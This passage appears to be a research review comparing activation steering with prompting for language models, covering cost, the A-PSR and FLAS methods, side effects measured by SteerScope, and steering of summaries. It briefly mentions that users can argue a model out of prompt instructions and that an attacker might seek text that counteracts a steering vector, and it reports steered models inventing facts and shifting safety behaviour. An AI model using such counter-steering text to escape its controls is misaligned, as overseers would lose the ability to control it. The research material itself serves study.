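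Both attacks exploit a weakness of prompts, which is that a user can argue against the instructions in them. A vector contains no instructions to argue against, but an attacker who knew about it might look for text that counteracts its effect. These experiments didn't test that.

### What a vector costs to run

Papers often recommend steering because it is efficient. Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (2025), a post by the lead researcher on AxBench and RePS, calculates that steering saves very little compared with a prompt.

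A prompt takes up memory in the model's cache of keys and values. With L layers and keys and values of d_k and d_v numbers, a prompt of x tokens needs

x(d_k + d_v)L

numbers, while a vector needs only H, the width of the residual stream. The post's example has 32 layers, keys and values of 64 numbers each, and H = 4,096. One prompt token then takes 128 × 32 = 4,096 numbers, exactly as many as the vector. In a context of 4,096 tokens, a 100-token prompt takes up 2.4% of the cache and the vector adds 0.02%.

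The example understates how much memory a prompt uses in absolute terms, because 64 numbers is the size of a single attention head. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads with 128 numbers each, so one prompt token takes as much memory as 64 vectors. The prompt's share of the cache is still 2.4%, because the memory for all the other tokens grows by the same factor.

Prompts also add computation, since every new token has to attend to them. Per layer, the added share is

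x(2d_k + d_v) / [4H² + C(2d_k + d_v)]

where C is the length of the context. For a 50-token prompt in a 4,096-token context, this gives about 0.014%, compared with 0.0002% for a vector. (The post's own figures for prompts don't match its formula, but they are also tiny.) With the full set of heads in Llama 2 7B, the prompt's share would be about 0.5%.

These figures leave out the work of making the vector. Unlike a prompt, a vector needs training examples and a search for a steering strength. Stanford NLP adds that someone also has to store the vector and build it into the software that runs the model.

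### Methods that overtook prompting

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started from the prompt itself. They had a model generate responses with an instruction such as "be sycophantic", kept the successful ones, and ran the same responses through the model without the instruction. The difference between the two sets of activations is the edit that the prompt makes. It is large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas a stored vector usually has the same strength everywhere. Their method imitates the uneven pattern with

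h ← h + α · max(0, wᵀh + b) · z

where z is a trained vector, and w and b are a trained probe that sets the strength at each token. The full version, A-PSR, does this at every layer and trains all the edits together to reproduce the prompted activations.

On AxBench at layer 20, A-PSR scored higher than prompting on both the 2B model (0.871 vs. 0.731) and the 9B model (1.120 vs. 1.075). It scored higher because its answers included the concept more often, but on the 2B model they were also noticeably less relevant.

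Heyman and Vandeputte controlled for side effects more carefully in a test of three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They adjusted each method's strength until its answers were as coherent as those from prompting, then compared how strongly the answers showed each trait, scored from 0 to 100.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
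| Mean difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector with a strength for each token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| A-PSR (a strength for each token, every layer) | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

At matched coherence, the mean difference did much worse than a prompt. Training helped, as did using a separate strength for each token, but steering every layer helped most. When every layer was steered, vectors of constant strength did about as well as A-PSR.

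Prompting still worked better than A-PSR for instructions about format. The four models followed an average of 71.7% of the instructions with prompting and 67.7% with a version of A-PSR trained on responses instead of activations. Some instructions include a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single vector for "sections" can't specify. Without these instructions, A-PSR beat prompting on three of the four models. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, 2026) reports a similar pattern across steering methods, with control often getting worse as the requested behaviour becomes more specific.

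Using both worked best. The single-layer version together with the prompt reached 87.9%, while average coherence fell from 87.4 to 84.2.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains one network for all concepts. Its method, FLAS, takes a description of the concept and moves the activation in three steps, each computed from the result of the previous one. On concepts left out of training, FLAS scored 1.015 on the 2B model and 1.113 on the 9B model, against 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. It used one fixed strength for every concept, so its scores did not benefit from tuning the strength for each one. But its lead on the 9B model is only 0.022, which is smaller than the margin of error of about 0.05 on its 2B score.

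FLAS is also much larger than a steering vector. Its network has 98 million parameters for the 2B model and 255 million for the 9B model, and its training covered 16,000 concepts. When trained on 1,900 concepts, it did worse than prompting.

### Damage outside the target

AxBench checks only two side effects, relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026) introduces a broader suite, SteerScope, and runs 23 methods through it on the same two Gemma 2 models. Its 15 measures cover:

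- how clearly the answers express the concept
- language quality and abilities: fluency, relevance, language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics and following precise instructions
- safety and reliability: truthfulness, two measures of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones
- how much of the effect survives in other languages, how many training examples a method needs, and how much the choice of examples matters

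The researchers sort the methods by how they obtain the edit. Eight need no optimisation, including the mean difference, principal components, rotations and sparse autoencoder features. Nine train an edit or a classifier, including probes, RePS, LoReFT and A-PSR. FLAS and HyperSteer use a network that produces edits from a description. The other four are LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompt.

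The table shows some results for the 9B model, on 50 concepts and English prompts. The figures are changes from the unsteered model on the 0-to-2 scales, except in the last column, which gives the gain in the overall score on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts as a share of the gain in English.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in overall score | Kept in other languages |
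|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 95% |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 | 86% |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 | 96% |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 80% |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 76% |
| RePS | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 76% |
| FLAS | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 70% |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 94% |
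| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 61% |
| Mean difference | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 88% |
| Probe weights | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 123% |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 | – |
| Random vector | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |

A-PSR had the highest overall score, and the trained methods generally did better than those without optimisation. Two of the methods without optimisation, a rotation and one that edits selected components, produced no more of the concept than a random vector did. The mean difference did little better here than in AxBench, even though one model wrote both responses in each pair, so mismatched authorship was probably not its main problem.

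The researchers measured damage by averaging 11 side-effect measures, each as a share of its range. At its best overall setting, A-PSR had an average loss of 11% on the 2B model and 12% on the 9B model. No steering method expressed the concept more clearly than the tailored prompt without causing more damage on average. This held for over 99% of a million random weightings of the measures, and for about 90% of weightings that put nearly all the weight on a few measures.

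This result is weaker than it may sound, because a method that does very little damage is hard to beat on both effectiveness and damage, even if it is only moderately effective. A-PSR did express the concepts more clearly than the tailored prompt. Part of the prompt's advantage probably comes from the model's ability to disregard an instruction that doesn't apply. A multiple-choice question leaves no room to mention the Golden Gate Bridge, so a prompted model can answer it normally, while a steering vector still changes the activations.

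Prompts also differ in their side effects. The fixed prompt tells the model to include the concept even if the answer doesn't make sense, and it reduced relevance far more than A-PSR did for about the same gain. Prompting's good record on side effects therefore depends largely on having another language model write the prompt.

A-PSR needs enough data to outperform prompting. In a separate test with 24 examples per concept, prompting scored 1.06 on the 9B model and A-PSR scored 0.91. The mean difference and HyperSteer kept a larger share of their full effect with few examples, while A-PSR, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more.

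Rankings also depend on which side effect is measured, and refusals of harmless requests agreed least with the other measures. Some weak edits improved general knowledge scores on the 2B model, but the gains disappeared or became losses when the researchers reversed the vector. Side effects can also be unpredictable. *SteeringSafety* (2026) found that steering on hallucination shifted political views by up to 21% to the right in one model and 19% to the left in another. An earlier version of the paper found that the mean difference was a generally consistent choice across three models, but that some combinations of method, model and target severely reduced safety.

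### Steering summaries

The AxBench task is artificial, because few people want a model to mention a particular concept, such as a bridge, in every answer. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026; first published as a workshop paper in 2025) tested steering on a task closer to ordinary use, controlling the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries. It used 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters to summarise chats, news and scientific papers. Each mean-difference vector came from 100 contrast pairs.

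The table gives average scores for news summaries by the smallest Llama model. Sentiment runs from −1 to 1, and a lower readability score means simpler language.

| Property | Vector at −2 | Vector at −1 | Discouraging prompt | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Vector at 1 | Vector at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
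| Readability | 6.69 | 6.52 | 7.19 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At a strength of 1, the vectors had roughly the same effect as the prompts. At 2, they had a much larger effect on topic and sentiment, but quality began to fall. On the 8B Llama model, summaries stayed about as close to the reference summaries as without steering for sentiment strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, and got steadily worse outside that range. With the toxicity vector, quality fell sharply above a strength of 1. Prompting had almost no effect on quality. On larger models, the two methods gave similar control.

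Strong steering damaged the summaries. The model first made up facts that suited the target, such as happy events the article didn't mention, and at higher strengths it repeated words associated with the target. The invented facts are worse in practice, because a fluent summary that contains them looks fine to anyone who hasn't read the article.

Combining prompting with steering gave the strongest control. On the 12B Gemma model, a matching prompt plus a vector at a strength of 0.5 shifted sentiment about as much as the vector alone did at 1.5. At high strengths, the combination damaged quality more than steering alone, so the benefit comes from using a weaker vector. Braun and colleagues also tried switching the vector off at tokens where the activation already looked more positive than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened the control.

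### What the tests can decide

The comparisons are fairly good evidence that a simple contrastive vector is worse than a good prompt at getting a model to bring up a concept that can be described in words. AxBench tuned the vector's strength separately for each concept, and prompting still did better. Prompting also did better in the tests at matched coherence and in SteerScope, which reports results over a range of strengths but bases its overall scores on one chosen strength per method.

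Rankings among the better methods are less certain. AxBench and SteerScope mainly use GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In a small check, its scores had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings, compared with 0.57 between two people's ratings, so it does about as well as a person, but the scores are noisy. Methods also don't always get the same data. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* compares steering against LoRA and ReFT on 11 tasks. The steering methods use one dataset to find the vector and another to tune its strength, while the fine-tuning methods use only the second.

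None of these studies includes PPLM or a vector estimated from rollout returns. The method in SteerScope most similar to PPLM and K-Steering is ODESteer, which trains a classifier on activations and follows its gradient in ten steps. It raised the overall score by only 0.04 on the 9B model. This poor result comes from one such method on one kind of task, so it is weak evidence about classifiers trained on rewards. The evidence on policy gradient steering is limited to games, including the small gridworld where it beat contrastive methods.

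The choice of task matters even more in comparisons with prompting. Every AxBench concept starts as a written description, which is easy to turn into a prompt. Steering from returns is meant for behaviour that is easier to score than to describe, such as good chess. Telling a model to "play well" may not help much, but no study has compared prompting with steering from returns on such tasks.

### Reasons to steer anyway

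Some researchers value steering for reasons that these rankings don't measure. The SteerScope researchers point to its adjustable strength, which lets a user push a concept further than the tailored prompt does if they accept the resulting damage. Wu and colleagues' main practical argument is that steering is robust, because users can't prompt a model to ignore a vector. They acknowledge in the RePS paper that they haven't fully explored what access to a model's internals makes possible.

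Others use steering to study models. Heyman and Vandeputte treat A-PSR as a simplified account of what a prompt does inside the network. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, A-PSR matched the original prompt's activations from layer 10 onward more closely than other prompts asking for the same trait did. This makes it a good imitation of the prompt, although it had an advantage over the other prompts because it was trained to match those activations.

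A-PSR adds a single fixed direction at each layer, and on the 9B model it scored 1.120, close to the 1.185 that FLAS reached on concepts from its own training set. This is evidence against Jin and colleagues' conclusion that effective steering has to be nonlinear. They base that conclusion on FLAS, whose edits follow curved paths that differ between tokens, and whose score fell from 1.015 to 0.837 when it used one step instead of three.
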